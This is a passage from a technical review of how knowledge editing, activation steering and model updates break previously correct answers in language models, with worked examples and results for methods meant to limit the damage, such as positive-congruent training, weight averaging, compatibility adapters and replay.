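| Knowledge (F1) | 0.62 | 0.09 |

The refusal test mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. All four models tested to 10,000 edits ended with the same F1 score of 0.33. They had probably stopped distinguishing between the two kinds of request. A model that always gives the same response scores about 0.33 if the two kinds are equally common and the F1 score is an average over both. Suresh and Hariharan suggest instead that refusal behaviour may be less sensitive to editing than knowledge is.

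Some of the results look unreliable. Edit success was between 48% and 49% in all four models after 5,000 edits, but GPT-J was back at 98% after 10,000. GPT-J's scores on most other tests had barely changed at 5,000, so a faulty run seems more likely than temporary damage. Suresh and Hariharan leave the question open.

Edits can also do damage even when they fail. On Gemma 2, a small Google model, edit success was only 45%, yet the neighbour score fell from 86% to 55%. Accuracy on unrelated questions in a second dataset fell from 12% to 0.5%.

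### The text that defines what to preserve

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all use a sample of text, by convention from Wikipedia, to determine which directions to protect. Kwon and colleagues compared 100,000 Wikipedia articles with 100,000 texts that the model generated, each from one random token. The generated texts included code, mathematics and several languages.

The choice made an enormous difference to Qwen3-8B after 5,000 AlphaEdit edits, made one at a time:

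| Qwen3-8B | Before editing | Wikipedia sample | Model's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 88.2% | 0.2% | 56.5% |
| General knowledge | 73.0% | 40.2% | 60.9% |
| Edit success | | 81.4% | 85.3% |
| Neighbour prompts | | 57.3% | 36.9% |

With Wikipedia as the sample, maths performance collapsed while much of the general knowledge survived, as the two-number example would suggest. After 20,000 edits in one batch, the maths scores were 10.9% and 79.9%. Kwon and colleagues counted a final answer as correct only if it matched exactly, and they note that the collapse could partly reflect lost formatting rather than lost reasoning.

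They say the improvement does not reduce the quality of the edits. But the neighbour score was 20 points lower with the model's own text than with the Wikipedia sample, and it was also lower in the other two models after 5,000 edits made one at a time, which suggests that quality did suffer. Neighbour prompts are encyclopaedic, so it makes sense that a Wikipedia sample protects them better. Changing the sample seems to reduce the damage but also to move some of it to the neighbour prompts.

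The large effect under AlphaEdit appeared only in Qwen3. OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 kept most of their abilities with either sample. However, after 20,000 edits with the Wikipedia sample, only 25% of the edits to OLMo 2 and 39% of those to Llama 3.1 had worked, and a model's abilities are easier to preserve when it has learned little new information.

Under MEMIT, the choice of text mattered in all three models, but better text didn't prevent the damage. OLMo 2 got 77% of the maths problems right before editing. After 2,000 edits in one batch, it got 35% with Wikipedia and 48% with either its own text or a sample matching its published training data.

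### Judging when to trust a document

The most worrying evidence concerns how a model chooses between what it remembers and what a document states, a skill that none of the tests so far measures. Models often have to make this choice because many applications retrieve documents and put them in the prompt. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) tested whether editing 1,000 facts changes how a model makes this choice for other facts.

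Anand edited Qwen2.5-7B with facts from CounterFact and tested it on 174 facts about subjects that none of the edits mentioned. The unedited model had answered all 174 confidently and correctly under three prompt wordings. For each fact, Anand wrote four passages. One agreed with the model's answer, and the other three gave a different answer, one as a genuine update, one as a plain false claim, and one as a claim backed by unsupported authority.

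For each passage, the measure is a margin between two candidate answers:

margin = log P(answer in the passage) − log P(the other answer)

When the passage contradicts the model's memory, the margin compares the passage's answer with the remembered one. If the model gives 60% probability to the passage's answer and 10% to the remembered one, the margin is log 6, or about 1.8, and the model answers from the passage. If the margin is negative, the model answers from memory. The further the margin is from zero, the more confident the model is in its answer.

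An application can use this confidence by answering only when the margin is large. That works only if the model's mistakes tend to have small margins. To test this, Anand ranked the decisions from most to least confident and calculated the error rate among the top one, the top two, and so on down to all of them. The average of these error rates is the area under the risk-coverage curve. Four decisions with one mistake show how it works:

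| Position of the mistake | Error rate among the top 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Least confident | 0%, 0%, 0%, 25% | 6% |
| Most confident | 100%, 50%, 33%, 25% | 52% |

Accuracy is 75% in both rows. The average differs because only the first model's confidence is any guide to its mistakes.

Anand compared several editing methods with random changes to the same layers. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores 25%. The last column shows the rise in the average error rate just described.

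| Qwen2.5-7B after 1,000 edits | MMLU | Perplexity | Rise in average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 62.75% | 9.8 | 0 |
| Random change of matched size | 62.50% | 9.9 | +0.5 points |
| LoRA, gentle settings | 62.75% | 29.0 | +10.7 points |
| MEMIT | 60.50% | 11.5 | +10.2 points |
| Largest random change | 37.25% | 26.0 | +8.8 points |

Editing with gentle LoRA settings left the model's MMLU score exactly the same but made its confidence a much worse predictor of whether it is right to believe a document. The error rate in the quarter of decisions it was most confident about rose from 21.7% to 34.2%, while its overall error rate rose only about a third as much.

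The model typically relied more on its memory after LoRA edits and more on documents after MEMIT edits. When the passage made a plain false claim, both methods made the margins vary less across facts, reducing their standard deviation by about 36% to 38%. Averaging the margins would have hidden much of these changes, because the margins rose for some facts and fell for others.

The identical MMLU score is weaker evidence of an undamaged model than it looks. All of Anand's MMLU scores are multiples of 1/400, so the test probably had 400 questions, and the model got 251 right both before and after editing. As many as 149 answers could have gone from right to wrong while another 149 went from wrong to right. Perplexity also tripled, so something general had changed, as Anand acknowledges.

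It is unclear how much of the LoRA result is specific to editing. The largest random change gave a similar perplexity and raised error by 8.8 points, close to LoRA's 10.7, although it also ruined the MMLU score. In another control, Anand used LoRA to train the model to give each fact some other fact's answer. With more aggressive LoRA settings and 100 edits, this reduced the variation in margins as much as real edits did, so Anand treats the reduction at those settings as a side effect of fine-tuning. There is no such control for the gentle settings.

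The MEMIT results are better evidence that editing itself is responsible. MEMIT raised perplexity only slightly, yet it did more harm than the largest random change, which lowered MMLU by 25 points. Compared with MEMIT, a random change that lowered MMLU slightly more also left the margins much more varied (the ratios of standard deviations differed by 0.37, with a 95% interval from 0.28 to 0.45).

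To trace MEMIT's effect, Anand saved the changes it made to five layers and added them back separately. Each change alone had almost no effect on the variation in margins, so checking the layers one at a time would have suggested that the edits were harmless. But removing any one change and keeping the other four undid about half of the effect.

The last test used actual retrieval and free-text answers. For each fact, the model received a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one. Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.4% after MEMIT and to 47.1% after gentle LoRA. If the test used the same 174 facts, which is consistent with the percentages, MEMIT turned at least 24 correct answers about unedited subjects wrong. Real searches rarely return such an even mix of good and bad documents, so the loss in ordinary use may be smaller.

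The margins correctly predicted how the edited models would rank in this test, but they were less useful for single questions. For LoRA, they were better than the unedited model's confidence at predicting which facts would fail, but for MEMIT they were little better than chance.

The harm also appeared with reworded questions, with a second dataset and in a Mistral model. In Mistral, the amount of harm depended heavily on the order of the edits. Making the same 1,000 edits in three orders raised the average error by 4.7, 9.0 and 14.9 points.

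### Edit success in collapsed models

Anand also found editors that destroyed the model outright. Three of the five combinations of model and method fell to about chance on MMLU after 1,000 edits:

| Model and method | MMLU |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaEdit | 27.50% |
| Mistral 7B, MEMIT | 24.25% |
| Mistral 7B, aggressive LoRA | 21.25% |

Edit success stayed at 100% throughout, and locality looked normal. In the retrieval test, the AlphaEdit model answered only 2.9% of questions correctly.

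Anand describes these as published settings, except that, to save time, Anand estimated the directions to protect from 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000. MEMIT and AlphaEdit both depend on that estimate, and Kwon and colleagues' results show how much it can matter, so editing with the full sample might have done less damage.

The AlphaEdit collapse also depended on the order of the edits. Qwen scored 27.5% and 24.5% on MMLU after two of the orders, but 51.75% after a third. A developer who tried only the third order would have seen some damage but missed the collapse.

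## What activation steering breaks

Steering shifts the model's activations whenever it is switched on, even when an answer needs no correcting, and the shift often affects behaviour the developer wanted to keep.

### How a steering vector works

A steering vector usually comes from many pairs of contrasting prompts rather than one. For each behaviour, such as being concise, Ong and colleagues used about 50 pairs. Both prompts in a pair were the same, except that one expressed the behaviour and the other suppressed it. At one chosen layer, they recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt and calculated:

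v = mean activations with the behaviour − mean activations without it

They scaled v to length 1 and added it back at that layer, at every token of the prompt and the answer:

h becomes h + strength × n × v

Here h is the token's activation vector and n is the average length of such vectors at that layer. A strength of 0.05 therefore shifts h by 5% of that average length. Many descriptions leave out n and use h + strength × v.

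The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of prompts have in common, such as their subjects, but keeps every average difference between them, including unintended ones. If the concise examples also happen to be less friendly, the vector will make the model less friendly too.

Even perfect examples wouldn't prevent side effects. Suppose that a later layer sets the friendliness of the answer from a weighted sum of the activations, with weights r. Steering changes that sum by:

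shift = strength × n × (r · v)

As with gradients, the dot means multiplying number by number and adding the results. The shift is zero only if r and v are perpendicular, and directions for different behaviours usually overlap at least a little. (Real layers aren't this simple, so the formula is only approximate.)

Steering adds the same vector whatever the hidden state h is, so it pushes right answers as much as wrong ones. A right answer stays right if the model preferred it by a wide enough margin. In Li and Li's tool-choice study, for example, more than half of the correct decisions that steering was applied to in Phi-3.5-mini became wrong.

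### Correcting wrong minus signs

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) shows what happens when the same steering direction acts on both right and wrong answers. The paper uses solutions in which a model wrote one wrong plus or minus sign but did the rest of the arithmetic correctly. In one, Qwen 2.5 had to add four terms to get the determinant of a matrix. It wrote a minus where it needed a plus, so a term of −120 became +120 and the answer came out as 323 instead of 83.

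They tested five open models, with 14 to 72 billion parameters, on determinants and on integration by parts, a method in calculus that also produces many minus signs. They replayed each solution up to the sign in question. At a few late layers, they then weakened the model's push towards a minus:

new layer output = output − strength × (output · d) × d

The unit vector d represents a minus sign. At strength 1, the formula removes the layer's entire contribution along d. At strength 3, the strength used for the results below, it reverses that contribution and doubles it. Unlike a fixed steering vector, the formula makes a larger change when the layer contributes more along d.

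| Model | Determinants: wrong minus changed | Determinants: right minus broken | Integration: wrong minus changed | Integration: right minus broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 95% | 81% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 34% | 63% | 76% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 39% | 59% | 54% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 28% | 42% | 37% | 0% |
| Phi-4 14B | 3% | 1% | 4% | 0% |

On determinants, steering Llama broke 131 of 138 correct minus signs. Of the 42 signs it changed in wrong solutions, nine were already correct, so only 33 changes were repairs. Llama had solved 81% of the determinants unaided, so right answers would make up an even larger share of answers in ordinary use than in this test.

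A random direction of the same size changed only 1 of 923 signs, so the damage comes from what the steering direction represents rather than from disturbing the model in general. None of Llama's 72 correct plus signs broke, which suggests that steering removed minus signs whether or not they were right. Steering was less selective in Mistral, where it broke 42 of 53 correct plus signs on determinants. The vector in the medical triage study may have had a flaw similar to that of Llama's vector, if it made Qwen raise more alarms of every kind.

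Agarwal and colleagues write that the direction moves wrong answers more than right ones. Their counts don't support this as a general rule, because in five of the ten combinations of model and task, the direction changed correct minus signs at a higher rate than wrong ones. They may mean that it shifts the model's preference further on wrong answers. A larger shift doesn't necessarily change more signs, since a sign changes only when the shift exceeds the model's original preference for it.

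That lead explains much of Phi-4's result. On determinants, the sign Phi-4 had written led the opposite sign by a median of 17.8 in log-odds, or about 50 million to one, and the lead built up over about 15 layers. Steering broke almost none of Phi-4's correct answers because it changed almost none of its answers, right or wrong. A low break rate is therefore a good result only when the fix rate is high.

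In another experiment, copying average activations from correct solutions into wrong ones repaired almost nothing. Copying average activations from wrong solutions into correct ones broke 79 of 107 in Mistral but none of 130 in Llama.

All these results concern a single sign in a replayed solution. When models wrote their own solutions under strong steering, they often failed to reach a readable final answer, so Agarwal and colleagues could not measure on a large scale how many complete answers steering would fix or break.

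### Measuring collateral damage

To explain why shifts of the same size can do different amounts of damage, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, propose a formula. They treat each meaningful property of a text as a direction f in the space of activations. If steering moves the activations from h to x, the change along that direction is f · (x − h). Collateral damage is the average square of this change over all the properties that steering was not meant to affect:

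damage = average of (f · (x − h))² = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

The matrix Σ records which directions those properties share. Nobody can list every property a model represents, so Nguyen and colleagues estimate Σ from the model's activations on a sample of ordinary text, much as ROME estimates its matrix C. Suppose that each list of activations has only two numbers, and that Σ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

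| Shift | Length | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 4 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 2.08 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

This weighting assumes that a shift in the direction ordinary text uses most does four times as much damage as an equally long shift in the other direction. But a model might instead tolerate shifts better in directions where its activations already vary a lot.

To test the measure of damage, Nguyen and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-14B with two methods at many strengths and compared the measured damage with accuracy on six small benchmarks. The correlation was stronger than −0.9 on all six, so drops in accuracy closely matched the measured damage.

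This correlation alone doesn't show that the direction of the shift matters. Raising the steering strength makes the shift longer, which increases the measured damage and also tends to lower accuracy, so a measure based only on length might have correlated with accuracy nearly as well.

The steering methods Slerp and COAST both rotate activations towards the target while keeping their original length. Slerp takes the shortest route, while COAST, proposed by Nguyen and colleagues, looks for the end point with the least collateral damage. Averaged over all steering strengths, their accuracy differed by at most 0.33 points in any of four models, with similar success at the target. COAST was up to 20 points more accurate than plain vector addition at the same level of success, but since Slerp did about as well as COAST, most of that gain probably comes from keeping the original length. The measure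 of collateral damage may still be a useful warning when a developer tries several strengths, but its advantage over simply measuring the length of the shift seems small so far.

### Steering 67 behaviours

Accuracy is only one thing that steering can change. The 67 behaviours that Ong and colleagues studied range from using analogies to writing secure code. They recorded the side effects in a table called a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. They built one each for Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-7B, as follows:

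1. For each steering vector, find the widest range of strengths, from negative to positive, at which the text stays readable.
2. Choose five evenly spaced strengths in that range. At each one, generate four answers to each of 96 prompts. The prompts include vague requests, coding problems, upset customers and creative writing.
3. Have a separate language model score every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.
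4. For each prompt and behaviour, fit a straight line through the scores as the strength rises. The average slope over the 96 prompts is one entry in the matrix.
5. Multiply the slope by the width of the range to get the total change in score.

Ong and colleagues generated about 128,000 answers per model. They kept only the 47 to 52 steering vectors per model that changed the behaviour they targeted. They tested whether each side effect differed from zero, using a correction meant to keep false findings to about 5% of those reported.

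Between 33% and 50% of the pairs had a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale. This is the change from strong suppression to strong amplification, so the typical difference from the unsteered model would be about half as large. A few effects were much larger. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised initiative, meaning unrequested suggestions, by 1.09 points. Steering towards minimal answers lowered the use of examples by 0.92. In a small test, steering in a random direction changed scores by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the normal strength.

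Many of the side effects followed a single pattern, ranging from elaborate answers to terse ones, which explained about 64% of the variation in each matrix. A developer who steers towards one elaborate behaviour will therefore probably get several others with it. But about half of the significant effects stayed largely the same after Ong and colleagues removed this pattern, so checking only whether answers got longer would miss many side effects.

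Not all of these effects are damage, since extra examples might help a student even if they annoy an expert. The study measures average scores rather than right and wrong answers, so it doesn't provide a break rate. The scores also need some caution. A second language model ranked answers almost the same way, but when one of the researchers rated 15 behaviours without seeing the scores, agreement met the preset standard on only four.

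### Why similar vectors are a poor warning

A developer might try to predict side effects by checking whether two steering vectors point the same way. The standard measure is cosine similarity, which is the dot product v · w for two vectors v and w of length 1. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

Steering towards one behaviour often affects a second behaviour differently from how steering towards the second affects the first. The cosine similarity between their steering vectors can't capture this difference because it is the same in both orders. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Retesting confirmed the opposite signs for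 nearly all of these pairs in the Gemma models and for 46 of 53 in Qwen.

The direction that produces a behaviour can differ from the direction that reveals it, which would explain how this happens. Take two behaviours and lists of only two activations:

| | Steering vector v | Weights r that detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour A | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5) |
| Behaviour B | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1) |

The vectors are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is zero. Yet steering towards A raises the score for B by 0.5, because (1, 0) · (0.5, 1) = 0.5. Steering towards B lowers the score for A by 0.5.

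In the real models, cosine similarity explained between 1% and 19% of the variation in held-out side effects, and the best of several refined versions explained 23%. Steering towards other behaviours can also change how often a model refuses requests, and a vector's low similarity to the refusal direction did not predict that it would leave the refusal rate unchanged.

### Predicting side effects in advance

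Ong and colleagues then tried to forecast side effects without steering the model at all. They collected 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary answers from each model and used them to fit two things. One was a set of weights r for each behaviour, which predict its score from the activations at a later layer. The other was a matrix W, which predicts the activations at that later layer from those at the layer where steering would take place. The forecast for steering A and measuring B is:

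predicted effect on B = (W v_A) · r_B

It can differ between the two orders because it uses the steering vector of one behaviour and the detection weights of the other. The table shows how well each method ranked the side effects of a vector whose measured effects it had not seen, where 1 is a perfect ranking:

| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
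| Forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

These figures cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that were easiest to detect from activations. With all 67, the forecast scored 0.22 to 0.30.

The forecast correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases among the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest. Always guessing the more common direction was right in 50% to 58% of cases. Cosine similarity was right in 66% to 75% of its own strongest predictions, which was not significantly different from the forecast. The forecast is clearly better than cosine similarity at ranking side effects, but not clearly better at predicting their direction.

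The forecast also misses most of the serious side effects. The 10% of effects it predicted to be largest included only about a fifth of those that actually were. If a developer has already measured the side effects of other vectors in the same model, a list of the behaviours that are easiest to disturb works better. On average, 42% to 54% of the top five behaviours on such a list were among the largest side effects, compared with 25% to 34% for the forecast. A forecast can therefore suggest behaviours to add to a guard set, but a favourable one doesn't justify skipping tests.

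### Steering compared with prompting

Side effects might be acceptable if steering did something that a simpler method couldn't. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test suite called SteerScope and uses it to compare 23 methods, most of them forms of activation steering. The others were LoRA, full fine-tuning and two kinds of prompting. Each method had to make a model include a given concept in its answers, and most methods were tested on 500 concepts. The training data for each concept had 72 pairs of answers, with the concept present in only one answer of each pair.

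SteerScope has 15 metrics. One measures how clearly the concept appears in the answer, on a scale from 0 to 2. Eleven measure side effects on fluency, relevance to the request, knowledge, maths, language understanding, instruction following, truthfulness, social bias and safety. The other three measure how well steering carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training data.

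To combine the side effects, Yang and colleagues divide the loss on each metric by the length of its scale and take a plain average:

composite side effect = (loss on metric 1 + … + loss on metric 11) ÷ 11

A value of 0.10 means an average loss of ten percentage points. For methods with adjustable strength, the composite generally rose with the concept score.

The most successful steering method, A-PSR, learns a vector for every layer and adjusts its strength from token to token. On the two test models, it raised the concept score by 1.20 and 1.30 points, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. It made the models express the concept more strongly than the main prompting method did, in which another language model writes a short instruction to put before each request. But every steering method that had a stronger effect than this prompting method also had a larger composite side effect.

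Separate results for 50 concepts show the tradeoff on the larger model, Gemma 2 9B. All three columns are changes on a scale from 0 to 2, with English requests:

| Method | Concept | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | +1.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Fixed one-sentence prompt | +1.45 | −0.51 | +0.03 |
| A-PSR | +1.41 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| LoRA | +0.82 | −0.19 | −0.11 |
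| Difference between mean activations | +0.46 | −0.38 | −0.14 |
| Vector from randomly split examples | +0.03 | −0.02 | −0.03 |

The ordinary steering vector had less than half the effect of the written prompt and reduced both relevance and fluency more. Methods that train the vector generally had better tradeoffs than those that only average activations. The fixed prompt, which included an instruction to mention the concept even if it made no sense, also made the answers much less relevant.

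The ordinary vector did more damage when the requests were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish. It still made the model express the concept, but the loss of relevance grew from 0.38 in English to 0.67, so testing only in English would have underestimated the harm.

### How far the SteerScope result holds

The composite gives equal weight to all eleven metrics, but a developer might care far more about maths than about fluency. Yang and colleagues therefore recalculated it with a million random sets of weights. When every set was equally likely, in at least 99.8% of draws no method beat the written prompt on both concept score and side effects. When they favoured sets that put most of the weight on a few metrics, the figure was 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. The result therefore depends little on equal weighting, although some steering methods did beat prompting on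 particular abilities.

Even if the metrics are weighted differently, a gain in knowledge can cancel a loss in maths in the average. The separate score for each metric is also only a net change.

The choice of models is a more serious limit. Both are from Google's Gemma 2 family, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and are old and small by current standards. Most of the methods steered layer 20 in both, which is about three quarters of the way through the smaller model but less than halfway through the larger one. Another layer might have suited some methods better. The side-effect metrics also ranked the methods less consistently on the smaller model, so the ranking may well change in other model families.

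Yang and colleagues still see a use for steering. It needs no change to the weights, and a developer can adjust its strength continuously, which is hard to do with a prompt. It can also produce stronger effects than the written prompt if the developer accepts the damage. At low strengths, some vectors improved unrelated scores. On the smaller model, some raised accuracy on a knowledge test, and reversing them removed the gain or turned it into a loss.

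The comparison may also favour prompting because every target was a concept that a prompt can simply name. SteerScope doesn't test targets such as avoiding wrong minus signs, where asking the model might achieve little.

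## Reducing the number of broken answers

Apart from noise, a change can break only the answers it is applied to, so the simplest protection is to apply it only where the baseline is probably wrong. Other methods limit the damage during training or keep the old model available at run time. Most of these methods break fewer right answers partly because they also correct fewer wrong ones.

### Applying the change only to likely errors

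Suppose that a detector selects some of the cases, and let w be the share of these touched cases that the baseline gets wrong. With fix rate f and break rate b, the change gains right answers if w × f is greater than (1 − w) × b. Solving for w gives:

w > b ÷ (f + b)

In the running example, f = 40% and b = 7.5%, so the limit is about 16%. The change still fixes slightly more answers than it breaks when five out of six of the detector's alarms are false.

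Take a detector that flags 150 of the 200 wrong answers and 100 of the 800 right ones, so that w is 60%. If the two rates hold among the flagged cases, the results are:

| | Change applied to all 1,000 | Change applied to the 250 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 80 | 60 |
| Broken | 60 | 7.5 |
| Net change | +20 | +52.5 |

The developer gives up 20 fixes and avoids about 52 breaks.

The same limit helps to set the detector's threshold. Lowering the threshold flags more cases, which is worthwhile as long as more than 16% of the added cases are wrong, regardless of the share of wrong answers among those already flagged. If breaking an answer is λ times as bad as fixing one is good, the limit becomes λ × b ÷ (f + λ × b), or 27% when λ is 2.

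### Why the rates may not hold

Many detectors rely on signs of uncertainty, such as a small gap between the model's top two answers. Right answers with a small gap are also the easiest to break. In Li and Li's tool-choice study, for example, steering Phi-3.5-mini broke more than half of the right decisions that the router selected.

In the running example, the change breaks 60 answers when applied to everything. If all 60 are among the 100 right answers that the detector flags, the break rate among those answers is 60%, and the 60 breaks cancel the 60 fixes. The number of fixes is also uncertain, but at least 30 of the 80 must be among the flagged cases, because the detector misses only 50 wrong answers. The net change could be from −30 to +80. A developer who has already run the changed model on every test item can count the fixed and broken answers among the flagged cases directly.

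Sheng and Lu tried the reverse approach with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used the new model by default and the old one for the 10% of requests whose answers were most likely to have broken. Among questions on a general knowledge test that the old model had got right, the new model was less confident in a broken answer than in an unbroken one 82% to 85% of the time. In real use, nobody knows which questions the old model got right, and across all questions the figure fell to between 59% and 63%. The new model probably also has low confidence on questions that both models get wrong, where going back to the old model doesn't help.

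In the three cases Sheng and Lu report, the better of two signals caught 29% to 40% of the broken answers. Only one case had a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points, or about three of the 164 programming problems in the test. Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results, so a new test might show a smaller gain.

### Flagging an answer without changing it

A developer can send the flagged answers to a human reviewer instead of changing them automatically. A reviewer who was always right would fix all 150 flagged errors and break nothing, for a net gain of 150 right answers instead of 52.5. That takes 250 reviews, or about 2.6 for each right answer gained beyond what the automatic change achieves. Human review is the better choice when errors have serious consequences, when the change fixes few of the flagged errors, or when its break rate among flagged cases is high or unknown.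 It's a poor choice for an application with millions of cheap requests.

If no one reviews the flagged answers and the model withholds them all, users lose the 100 that are right. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* limits this loss by setting the threshold using groups of images kept out of training.

### Training the new model to agree with the old one

The methods that researchers have tested most directly on broken answers date from before 2025, and they tested them mainly on classifiers. Yan and colleagues introduced positive-congruent training in 2020 for image recognition. It adds a second term to the usual training error:

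loss = error on the right labels + sum of [weight × distance between new and old outputs]

The weight is α for examples the old model got wrong and α + β for those it got right. With the paper's settings, α = 1 and β = 5, a departure from the old model counts six times as much where the old model was right. The distance measure that worked best was half the sum of squared differences between the two models' raw scores.

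Yan and colleagues report broken answers and error rates, from which the fixed answers follow:

| Update | Training | Broken | Fixed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, trained again | Ordinary | 6.44% | 6.39% | −0.05 points |
| | Positive-congruent | 2.35% | 2.12% | −0.23 points |
| Larger network | Ordinary | 4.89% | 9.28% | +4.39 points |
| | Positive-congruent | 2.92% | 6.63% | +3.71 points |

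The method prevents the model from fixing wrong answers as well as from breaking right ones. With the larger network, it avoided 1.97 points of broken answers but lost 2.65 points of fixed ones, so it helps overall only if avoiding a broken answer matters at least 1.35 times as much as fixing a wrong one.

The results also depend on the weights. Imitating the old model only where it was right (α = 0, β = 1) left 5.25% of answers broken, and increasing β to 20 pushed both the share of broken answers and the error rate above those of ordinary training. When the new model had to learn additional categories, the best version of the method lowered broken answers only from 8.05% to 7.07%. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) addresses that case with a method that tries to preserve the gap between the right category's score and the scores of the other categories for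 the old categories. The paper warns that larger gaps for old categories can leave the model undertrained on the new ones.

### Averaging the old and new weights

A developer can also move a trained model part of the way back towards the baseline:

weights = α × old weights + (1 − α) × new weights

The toy model from the discussion of fine-tuning shows how this can work. The training step changed its weights from 0.5 and −0.6 to 0.8 and −0.3, which fixed one answer but broke another. With α = 0.5, the weights are 0.65 and −0.45, and all three answers are right. Half of the change is enough to fix the first answer but too small to overcome the margin by which the second was already right.

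For a LoRA adapter, the average is W + (1 − α)BA, so the developer only has to scale down the adapter's output.

Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, tested the method on RoBERTa, an early language model that they trained to classify short texts. They added training examples and continued training from the old model:

| Task | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Broken | Accuracy after averaging | Broken after averaging |
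|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-assistant requests | 81.8% | 83.2% | 2.8% | 83.4% | 1.4% |
| Banking questions | 82.8% | 86.3% | 1.6% | 85.5% | 0.8% |
| News topics | 85.0% | 88.3% | 2.4% | 88.0% | 1.5% |

Averaging removed between a third and a half of the broken answers. On banking questions, it also reduced a 3.5-point gain by 0.8 points. When the update added new categories, too large an α ruined accuracy on them because the old model had never learned them.

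For averaging to work, the new model has to start from the old one's weights. When Schumann and colleagues trained the new model from the original pretrained weights, it ended up three times as far from the old one, and averages of the two had low accuracy. A fine-tuned language model meets this requirement automatically. The developer can also try many values of α without training again. Averaging 16 new models before mixing in the old one halved the broken answers on voice-assistant requests again, to 0.7%, but required 16 training runs.

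### Compatibility adapters for updated language models

When a developer replaces the underlying language model, the old and new weights have no common starting point to average around. MUSCLE, the method that Echterhoff and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains a compatibility adapter instead. It starts as a copy of the new model's task adapter and continues training on the same task data. For each token:

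- If the compatibility adapter predicts the wrong token, the loss is the KL divergence from the old task model's predictions.
- If it predicts the right token, the loss is the KL divergence from the new task model's predictions.

| Update and task | Broken before | Broken after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2, completing a description | 10.3% | 6.1% | 72.9% | 79.5% |
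| Phi 1.5 to 2, maths | 5.9% | 4.2% | 48.2% | 50.7% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, completing a description | 3.1% | 3.3% | 78.0% | 77.9% |
| Phi 1 to 1.5, maths | 2.0% | 2.0% | 30.0% | 27.0% |

("Before" means the new model with its ordinary task adapter.)

The best result is a 40% reduction in broken answers, but some of that reduction comes from the model making fewer errors overall. The share of the Llama model's errors that were new fell less, from 38% to 30%. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that the adapter combines what both models know, which would explain the higher accuracy. The adapter helps little when the old model is much weaker than the new one. Phi 1 solved only 3% of the maths problems, and imitating it lowered the new model's accuracy by three points and prevented few broken answers.

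MUSCLE also needs both models to divide text into the same tokens, so it can't be used for an update such as Llama 2 to Llama 3. All the models in these tests are now several generations old.

### Penalising changes to important adapter weights

More recent work tries to protect old abilities during LoRA training. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, estimate how much each adapter weight matters to the old abilities and penalise changes accordingly:

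penalty = (λ ÷ 2) × sum of [importance × (current weight − starting weight)²]

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. A weight's importance is the square of its gradient on a small sample of old tasks. Changing a weight with an importance of 4 adds four times as much penalty as the same change to a weight with an importance of 1, so training mostly changes the less important weights.

They trained Llama 3.2 3B on school maths problems and measured forgetting on three tests of common sense and science:

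| Method | Old abilities | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 60.9% | 24.8% |
| Importance penalty, set to protect old abilities | 64.9% | 24.0% |
| Importance penalty, set to favour maths | 63.5% | 25.3% |
| Equal penalty on all weights, set to protect old abilities | 65.7% | 18.4% |
| Equal penalty on all weights, set to favour maths | 63.3% | 24.8% |
| MIGU, set to protect old abilities | 63.8% | 25.3% |

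The importance penalty kept four more points of the old abilities than ordinary LoRA and scored 0.8 points lower in maths, a difference within the variation between runs. When the penalty was strong, weighting it by importance prevented most of the loss in maths. At settings that caused no loss in maths, two simpler methods did nearly as well. These were the equal penalty and MIGU, which updates only the weights that produce the largest outputs.

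Sliwa and colleagues estimated importance from only one small batch from each of three datasets. They measured forgetting on the same three kinds of task, which favours the method. However, for two of the datasets, a sample from that dataset alone also reduced forgetting on all three tasks. They report average scores but not the number of broken answers.

### Replaying old data

Replay mixes material from the original training into the new training, so that losing old abilities raises the error:

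loss = error on new data + λ × error on old data

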